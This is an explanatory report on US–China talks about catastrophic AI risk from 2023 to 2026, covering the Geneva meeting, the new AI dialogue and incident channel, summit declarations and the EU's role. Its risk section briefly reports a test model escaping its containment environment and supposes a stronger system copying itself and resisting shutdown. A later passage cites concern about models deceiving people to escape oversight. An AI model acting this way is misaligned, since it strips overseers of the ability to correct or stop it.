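# Talks between the United States, the European Union and China on catastrophic AI risk

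## What the talks are about and who takes part

Governments have discussed catastrophic AI risk since 2023 at international summits, at the United Nations and in direct meetings, but no treaty on it exists. As of December 2026, the most important channel is between the United States and China. Their presidents set up a standing dialogue on AI in September 2026 and agreed to create a line for each country to warn the other of AI incidents. The European Union takes part in neither.

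### The risk and its sources

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital services or worse. Harms from biased hiring software and faked videos fall outside this definition. Concern centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence.

Such harm usually has one of three sources. The most obvious is misuse, in which people use a model to do damage they could not have done without it. A small group might have a model find flaws in the software that runs a national power grid, then use those flaws to keep the grid down through a winter. Smaller attacks already worry officials. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the main US voice in the talks with China, complained in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer systems, according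 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) cites the "Hugging Face incident", in which a model under test escaped the environment meant to contain it. The incident was not a catastrophe, but a far more capable system that escaped in the same way, copied itself to other computers and resisted every attempt to shut it down could cause one.

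AI could also escalate a conflict between states without any criminal or runaway model being involved. For example, one navy's AI system might mistake an exercise near Taiwan for the start of an attack and recommend a strike, and the other side's system might respond within seconds. Officers on both sides may have no time to find the mistake. According to Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

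The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both misuse and loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* explains that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. The remaining category of risk, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, is "systemic" risk, which covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report has no separate category for escalation between states.

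All of these harms can cross borders. An engineered disease travels with its carriers, and malicious code works on any machine with the flaw it exploits. Anyone abroad can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run or modify it beyond its developer's control. Users also switch suppliers easily. García Herrero reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, fell from around 70% to nearer 30% in a year, as cheap Chinese models filled the market for less advanced models. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and she notes that the figures measure volume, not revenue. Still, a US law that made every American model safe would leave much of the world's AI use unaffected.

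The basic case for talks is that some measures require other governments to cooperate. A government can test its own companies' models and harden its own power grid, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in another country. If it slows only its own developers, it alone gives up progress while its rival catches up. García Herrero calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories "a unilateral handicap".

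### What a government takes on

"Talks" is a loose word for arrangements that tie governments down to very different degrees.

| Form | What it is | What it obliges a government to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Official talks to exchange information and views | Turn up and take part; there is no duty to reach a text |
| Negotiation | Official talks meant to produce an agreed text | Bargain over the wording; it may still leave without signing |
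| Political commitment | A promise between governments that is not binding in law | Keep its word; a breach costs trust, but no court can enforce the promise |
| Treaty | An agreement between states that is binding in international law | Carry out its terms; a breach gives the other parties legal grounds to respond |

The September outcome belongs among the lighter forms. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the new body's task as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", which makes it a dialogue in the strict sense. The promise to build an incident channel (a standing line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident) is a political commitment. According to the same list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible",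 which implies a negotiation to settle the wording.

A US president can open a dialogue quickly, while a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. But a dialogue is less durable, because that president or a later one can let it lapse without breaking any law.

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks include only officials, who speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Bessent's meeting with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng shortly before the September summit was Track 1. The headline of CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) indicates that they discussed both AI and trade. Track 2 talks include only outsiders, such as academics, retired officials and company scientists, who can try out ideas that no serving official could voice but cannot make promises. Track 1.5 talks include both officials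 and outsiders. Expert meetings often follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The Forum for Cooperation on AI met under this rule in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

After a Track 1 meeting, each government normally publishes its own account, called a readout, and the two readouts can differ. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews quotes both versions in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's text does not use it.

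In November the American and Chinese accounts differed in substance. Bessent counted the understanding on military decisions among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. The omission makes it harder to hold China to the promise, though it does not prove that Bessent was wrong.

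### The three parties

American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest frontier models. The United States also holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. The White House sets policy. Its executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, but the scheme is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. A separate federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with five developers, and Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the two schemes will connect. Washington wants the talks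 to bring fewer misunderstandings, an exchange of testing methods and early warning of serious incidents, according to a speech by Bessent covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also wants information, and former US officials told the *South China Morning Post* that talks offer a view of China's advances and weak points, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he did not want to give up the US lead, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

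China has about 15% of the same pool of computing power and many capable developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), MiniMax and Alibaba (maker of Qwen). García Herrero thinks they are closing the gap with the United States. They also compete hard on price. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. China's weak point is chips. Bessent thinks its chip industry is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. Under Xi and the Communist Party leadership, several bodies share AI policy, including the Foreign Ministry, the state planning commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Beijing wants a stable relationship with Washington on equal terms and a larger role in writing global rules. In July 2026 it gathered 29 signatories for a new World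 AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. It talks readily about keeping AI under human control, but at the September summit Xi did not agree to slow development. García Herrero thinks he had good reason, because China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States and a freeze now would lock in the current ranking just as China's advantages begin to take effect.

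The European Union has much less of the technology. It has Mistral, a French developer, but Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) judges that it lacks the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models to compete on equal terms. In November Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, spoke of a €30 billion plan for seven AI "gigafactories"; Global Times' *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper, put the real need at €500 billion or more. The Commission proposes and enforces EU law, while the European Parliament and the 27 member states' governments pass it. Defence remains largely a national matter, so the EU could offer only limited commitments in talks on military escalation. The Union's main asset is the AI Act, which already provides for model evaluation and incident reporting, although in 2026 the EU delayed the Act's obligations for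 high-risk uses by 16 months. In talks, the EU wants common rules based on independent science. Its representative at the UN's Geneva meeting in July, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Von der Leyen went further in September and endorsed a slower pace for frontier development. García Herrero, writing from a European point of view, doubts that anyone in Washington or Beijing was listening.

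### How likely a catastrophe is

Well-informed people disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can measure because one has never happened. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Since 2023, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has dismissed as preposterous the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay on the danger in September, China's Foreign Ministry called it fearmongering.

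Tanner and colleagues' account of the first report from the UN panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, includes no such figure. The panel finds that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. These findings support early precautions, but a finance minister could not use them to judge whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

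People's views on AI policy don't reliably show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Amodei's essay called on developers to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, resisted. García Herrero sees the split as commercial as much as philosophical. There is some support for this view, since Amodei paired his proposal with tighter export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad), which would help preserve the American lead. A person can also take the danger seriously but oppose a slowdown because they think the other country would not join it. When Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins", he was talking about the race and did not estimate the risk.

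The probability of extinction matters because it determines how much a government could justify giving up to reduce the risk. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction equals an expected loss of some 830 million lives. A government that believed this estimate would have grounds to accept years of slower growth, provided that the delay really lowered the risk. At one in a million, the expected loss is about 8,300 lives, which would still justify a warning line that costs very little, but hardly a halt to the most valuable industry of the decade. Two governments that disagree completely about the odds can therefore still agree on inexpensive measures. To agree on measures that require large economic sacrifices, both must believe that the danger is large and have some confidence that the other side will do its part. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at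 Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

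## US–China talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials have held only two sessions on AI risk that either government has confirmed. The first was a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and the second was part of a round of trade consultations in New York in September 2026. The two countries' presidents have also raised AI at five summits since November 2023. These meetings have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue and a promise to build an incident channel. They have also produced an understanding on military decisions, though only the American side has described it.

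### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a later article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese team was led by the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, a diplomatic office that does not usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The science ministry, the state planning commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration had supporting roles.

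Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer works on AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. On his account, an American who asked how Chinese laboratories test whether a model can help design a pathogen would have been asking a diplomat who wanted to discuss chips.

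This picture may be a little too simple, since four Chinese agencies with technical or economic expertise attended. The two sides' difference in purpose probably mattered more than their difference in knowledge. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. If so, Beijing would gain something from any meeting that nobody walked out of, while Washington would gain nothing until China answered questions about matters such as how it tests its models.

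In their readouts, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to restrictions on their AI industry. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in setting global rules, and the United States did not endorse that. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a joint project.

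The two governments agreed at some point to hold a second round, Geopolitechs reported, but it never took place. Easier access to chips in return for Chinese safety commitments could have given both delegations what they came for. Washington rejected that bargain in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do so again. Without it, the Chinese diplomats had little to take home and little reason to press the technical agencies for answers. No further meeting was scheduled when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

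Assessments of the Geneva meeting differ. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter that follows Chinese AI safety policy, gives the meeting some credit in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It traces the November 2024 statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, back to Geneva. Singer finds no meaningful progress. The statement came six months after the meeting, but that alone does not show that the Geneva delegations contributed much to it.

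### Why Washington changed its mind in 2026

Donald Trump's government has been lukewarm about restarting the talks, according to Geopolitechs, although many observers expected him to restart them when he returned to the White House. In 2025 the two countries' dealings over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called for the official dialogue to resume. A month later, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was speaking for the Chinese government, but their remarks suggest that it would have needed little persuading to resume the talks.

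The technology changed in the spring. In April Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in finding them. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and told the banks to prepare. The threat to banks may also help explain why the Treasury, an unusual department to handle AI safety, came to lead the talks.

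Although Mythos is an American model, it prompted American officials to go to Beijing. Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos, but nobody in Washington can decide who uses a Chinese model of the same strength, and Singer expected such models soon. A criminal group with a model this capable would be as dangerous to a bank in Shanghai as to one in New York. Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

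Two other conditions had improved since Geneva. American officials felt secure in their lead, so they could discuss safety without appearing to beg for a pause. Bessent described China as "substantially behind us". China had also begun to invest more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that its results resembled his company's. American experts who asked about testing in 2026 could expect their Chinese counterparts to have results to compare.

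Alarm over Mythos best fits the timing of the Trump administration's turn towards talks, though nobody outside the administration can be sure how much it mattered. Chinese state media and commentators, as summarised by Asia Times (2026) in July, say the administration sought talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai that month. But Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the Shanghai event. Former US officials have cited a closer look at Chinese progress as a benefit of talks, but Washington would have wanted that just as much in 2025, so it does not explain the change.

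### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. Trump said that "we want to have some guardrails", but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Bessent counted the coming talks on AI "protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements.

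The presidents had agreed to talk before their governments had agreed on a subject, the same weakness that had spoiled the Geneva talks. The Chinese announcement did not define the scope, and Bessent's covered only keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader scope when he urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the summit had been "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

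Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start. Relations over AI were difficult in the meantime. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the administration pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident linked to China. It was also considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, thought the officials might agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

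The session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before the presidents met in Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American, with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also taking part. Most of the business made public that day concerned trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, and names no AI specialist from either country. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 24 September China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. Bessent said the Americans had proposed at the session a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

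Discussing AI alongside trade solved some of the problems of the Geneva talks. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and Bessent a cabinet member, so both have direct access to their presidents. They had a working relationship and a series of meetings that would continue even if nobody organised a separate one on AI. Because the same officials discuss trade, China can in principle raise complaints about chips under another agenda item, so that they don't take up the AI session.

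But the arrangement also has drawbacks. Sharing a day with tariffs and investment leaves little time for a technical subject, and finance ministers and trade negotiators are unlikely to be able to explain how to test a model for dangerous abilities. If the trade talks break down, the AI talks may end too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. It is also unclear which Chinese ministry is in charge, so American officials may not know whom to contact to schedule the next session. The Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue in May, the Commerce Ministry reported on the New York session, and the Foreign Ministry was again answering questions about it on 28 September.

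### What the presidents agreed in September

Xi's state visit to the United States ran from 23 to 25 September, with the main talks at the White House on the 24th. Both governments then published lists of results. The White House released its list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council and Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the Chinese list the next day, with AI as the seventh of its eight items.

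*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reprints the main AI passage from each list. Apart from the name of the technology, the passages are close to identical:

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it, to exchange views on risks and benefits | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it, for the same purpose |
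| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |

The American and Chinese wordings differ slightly on the date. A meeting in October would have fit only the American wording, but the latest possible date under both was 30 November.

Neither passage states who will attend, how often the dialogue will meet, or what topics it will take up beyond "risks and benefits". Ben Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The definition of a frontier model that Triolo had hoped for does not appear. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) finds no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, but cites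 analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

Meanwhile, Trump said publicly that he wanted no new rules. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of the 24th he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" A few hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed the warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

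Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy do not fully match. The gap is narrower than it looks, because promises to talk and to send warnings do not stop any company from training or releasing a model. Trump could accept both and still oppose guardrails in the sense he seems to have in mind. Xi gave up no more than Trump did, because a general call for human control does not restrict any particular laboratory either. As long as Trump opposes guardrails, American officials can exchange information with their Chinese counterparts, but they will struggle to accept a limit on what American companies build.

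Anthropic's Dario Amodei had recommended a different order to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Countries would first make small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check one another's compliance, and only then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, and only between themselves. This is easier because neither government has to give anything up, but they will be reporting incidents to each other before they have agreed on what counts as a breach.

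When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the US–China dialogue was enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said that China supported the UN as the main channel but was still willing to continue exchanges with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

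On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what Washington wants from the dialogue, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reports that, in addition to his agenda from May, he now expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but he told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries and said their interests would not always coincide.

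Exchanging testing methods is close to what the American experts had wanted in Geneva and what Singer had recommended in May. It is also the first item on the American list that needs specialists to carry it out. A senior official can easily propose an incident channel, but people comparing test results have to bring data and understand each other's methods.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The meeting lasted an hour, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. In the Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The readout does not indicate whether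 the plan will cover AI, and it omits the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. BigGo is an aggregator that condenses financial news, and its summary gives no source for the phrase. The Chinese readout mentions no such agreement, and neither did Bessent in the remarks that AsiaOne carried, though he had every reason to publicise one. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day as BigGo's summary, suggests disagreement. BigGo's summary appeared a day before Bessent spoke, so it may be a loose early version of the understanding on military decisions. The claim should not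 count as an outcome until a government or a news organisation with its own reporters confirms it.

No public record has come to light that officials held the exchange both governments had promised for November. Neither the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's account mentions a session of the AI dialogue. China did publicise a similar event that month. Its Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which handles tariff reductions, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. If the AI dialogue had met, one would expect a similar announcement.

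The session may still have taken place. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. A conversation between the presidents would technically fulfil the promise but achieve very little of Bessent's plan, because two presidents with an hour for trade, Taiwan and all other topics cannot compare methods for testing models. Their next chance comes in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

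### What the record teaches about preparing a delegation

| Meeting | Who led | AI agenda | Output on AI | Next date set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Whether to open government talks | Decision to talk | None published |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US: National Security Council and State Department. China: Foreign Ministry | US: extreme risks and misuse. China: stable relations and export controls | Separate readouts, no joint text | None published |
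| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | AI and nuclear weapons | Statement on human control of nuclear decisions | None published |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Possible guardrails; access by non-state actors | Agreement to open a dialogue | None official; Bessent expected talks in four to eight weeks |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | US: Treasury, with the Trade Representative. China: Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Warning each other of incidents | US proposal for an incident channel | The presidents' summit, four days later |
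| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Future of the dialogue; human control | Dialogue set up; channel agreed in principle | November 2026, no day given |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Security risks; human control; military use | Understanding on military decisions, by the US account only | None for the dialogue; presidents to meet in mid-December |

The easiest improvement would be to ask, weeks ahead, who is coming and what they think the meeting is for. In 2024 the name of the lead Chinese office indicated that Beijing was preparing for diplomacy. The Americans could have asked for China's science ministry to lead a separate technical session, or sent diplomats to handle the diplomatic relationship while the experts talked. A delegation for the current dialogue needs both diplomats and technical experts, because He Lifeng and Bessent can approve an exchange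 of testing methods but cannot conduct one.

The American team should also agree on its answer about export controls before it leaves for the talks. The Chinese side raised them in Geneva, and according to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September. The team can refuse, but everyone on it should give the same answer. Bessent has had to play down differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, and a negotiator who knows of such a split will try to use it.

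Technical staff need instructions on what they may reveal, because without them a careful expert will probably say nothing useful and a careless one may say too much. Singer would let them discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. He would not let them describe the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or share specialised biological knowledge that could add to the danger. He also wants officials to set these limits with the companies, which know their models best, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

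The Americans should be ready to provide whatever they ask of China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but warns that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone had defined. China would probably reject a ready-made American testing standard for that reason. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests some easier starting points, including a discussion of terminology and exercises in which each country works through the same imagined AI accident. Neither would require a company to change its plans, so Trump's objection to guardrails should not prevent them.

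Finally, the delegation should agree on an exact date for the next session before going home. The September texts named November but no day, place or responsible official, so when the month ended without a public session, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether they had cancelled it, postponed it or never arranged it.

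## Choosing the participants: two governments, three or many

The United States, the European Union and China have no standing three-way forum on AI. Each pair has held its own talks, and all three take part in some larger bodies. They have endorsed the same text at only two of the international AI summits, Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026, both times along with dozens of other governments.

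### Who belongs to what

| Forum | United States | European Union | China | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declaration warning of "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Leaders' declaration, statement on safety science, ministers' statement on severe risks |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
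| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declaration on voluntary projects |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing its members | Welcomed it; only member states have votes | Wants it to focus on capacity-building | Reports on the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Objects to it | Takes part | Supports it | Co-chairs' summary, July 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Signed the founding statement | Signed | Did not sign | Plans for shared research and testing |
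| G7 | Member | Takes part | Not a member | Voluntary code of conduct for developers, 2023 |
| EU–China talks | Outside | Party | Party | Trade consultations with no AI group |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Outside | Founder and host | Founding agreement, July 2026 |
| US–China AI dialogue | Party | Outside | Party | Promise of an incident channel |

The first summit dealt mainly with frontier models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed it, as did the European Union. No later summit text that all three endorsed mentions harm on that scale.

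China signed none of the three texts of the Seoul summit, published together in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed two of them, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the third. The ministers' text is more detailed than the Bletchley one. In it, they expressed concern about models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Chinese officials had met their American counterparts in Geneva only a week earlier, so Beijing was not avoiding the subject altogether. The UK government also announced that 16 companies, including at least one from China, had signed separate safety commitments.

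The United States did not sign the statement at the Paris summit. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China and the EU but not the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series.

In New Delhi, the United States, China and the EU all endorsed a summit declaration again. The copy of *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers, including all three and each of the EU's 27 member states. Fortune (2026) counted 88 and judged the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. In the declaration, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects on matters such as skills and access to computing power. Its closest reference to catastrophic risk is a remark that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

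So China did not endorse the most detailed summit text on severe risks, and the most widely endorsed text contains almost nothing about them. Four summits are too few to prove that wider agreement always means less content, and each host also shapes the agenda. India, for example, wanted to talk about development. Still, the only large summit at which the United States, the European Union and China all endorsed a strong text was three years ago.

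The UN bodies have the widest membership, but Washington opposes them. When the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its scientific panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that only the United States pushed back, while China strongly supported a global framework. The Dialogue went ahead in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries. It ended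 with a co-chairs' summary, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

Two smaller groups include the Americans and Europeans but leave China out. One is a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, which grew from the Seoul statement on safety science. The other is the G7, a group of rich democracies in which the EU also takes part. Even without China, the G7's members disagree about AI. Before their summit in Évian in June 2026, the EU, the United States and Canada had all set out competing visions for it, Scott (2026) wrote in Tech Policy Press.

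China's World AI Cooperation Organization has grown since July. Its 29 original members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. At least seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). By November the ministry's spokesman counted 38, and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), published on a personal news page. The spokesman said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries. It is therefore an unlikely place to negotiate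 limits on frontier models, especially as the United States has not joined.

The EU has held its own talks with both the United States and China. Under Joe Biden, the United States discussed AI with the EU in a Trade and Technology Council, which held six ministerial meetings between 2021 and 2024. More recently, Washington has tried to expand an AI alliance that it leads and has met opposition in Europe, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The EU and China put AI on the agenda of their High-Level Digital Dialogue in September 2023, and in June 2026 they set up a mechanism for trade and investment disputes. Ng (2026), in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, lists its four working groups, which cover the trade balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the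 World Trade Organization, but not AI safety.

### Why three-way talks are hard

Either the United States or China could noticeably slow frontier AI development by restraining its own companies, but the EU could not. If the talks turned to mutual restraint, the United States and China would each want restraint from the other, and the EU would have little of its own to offer.

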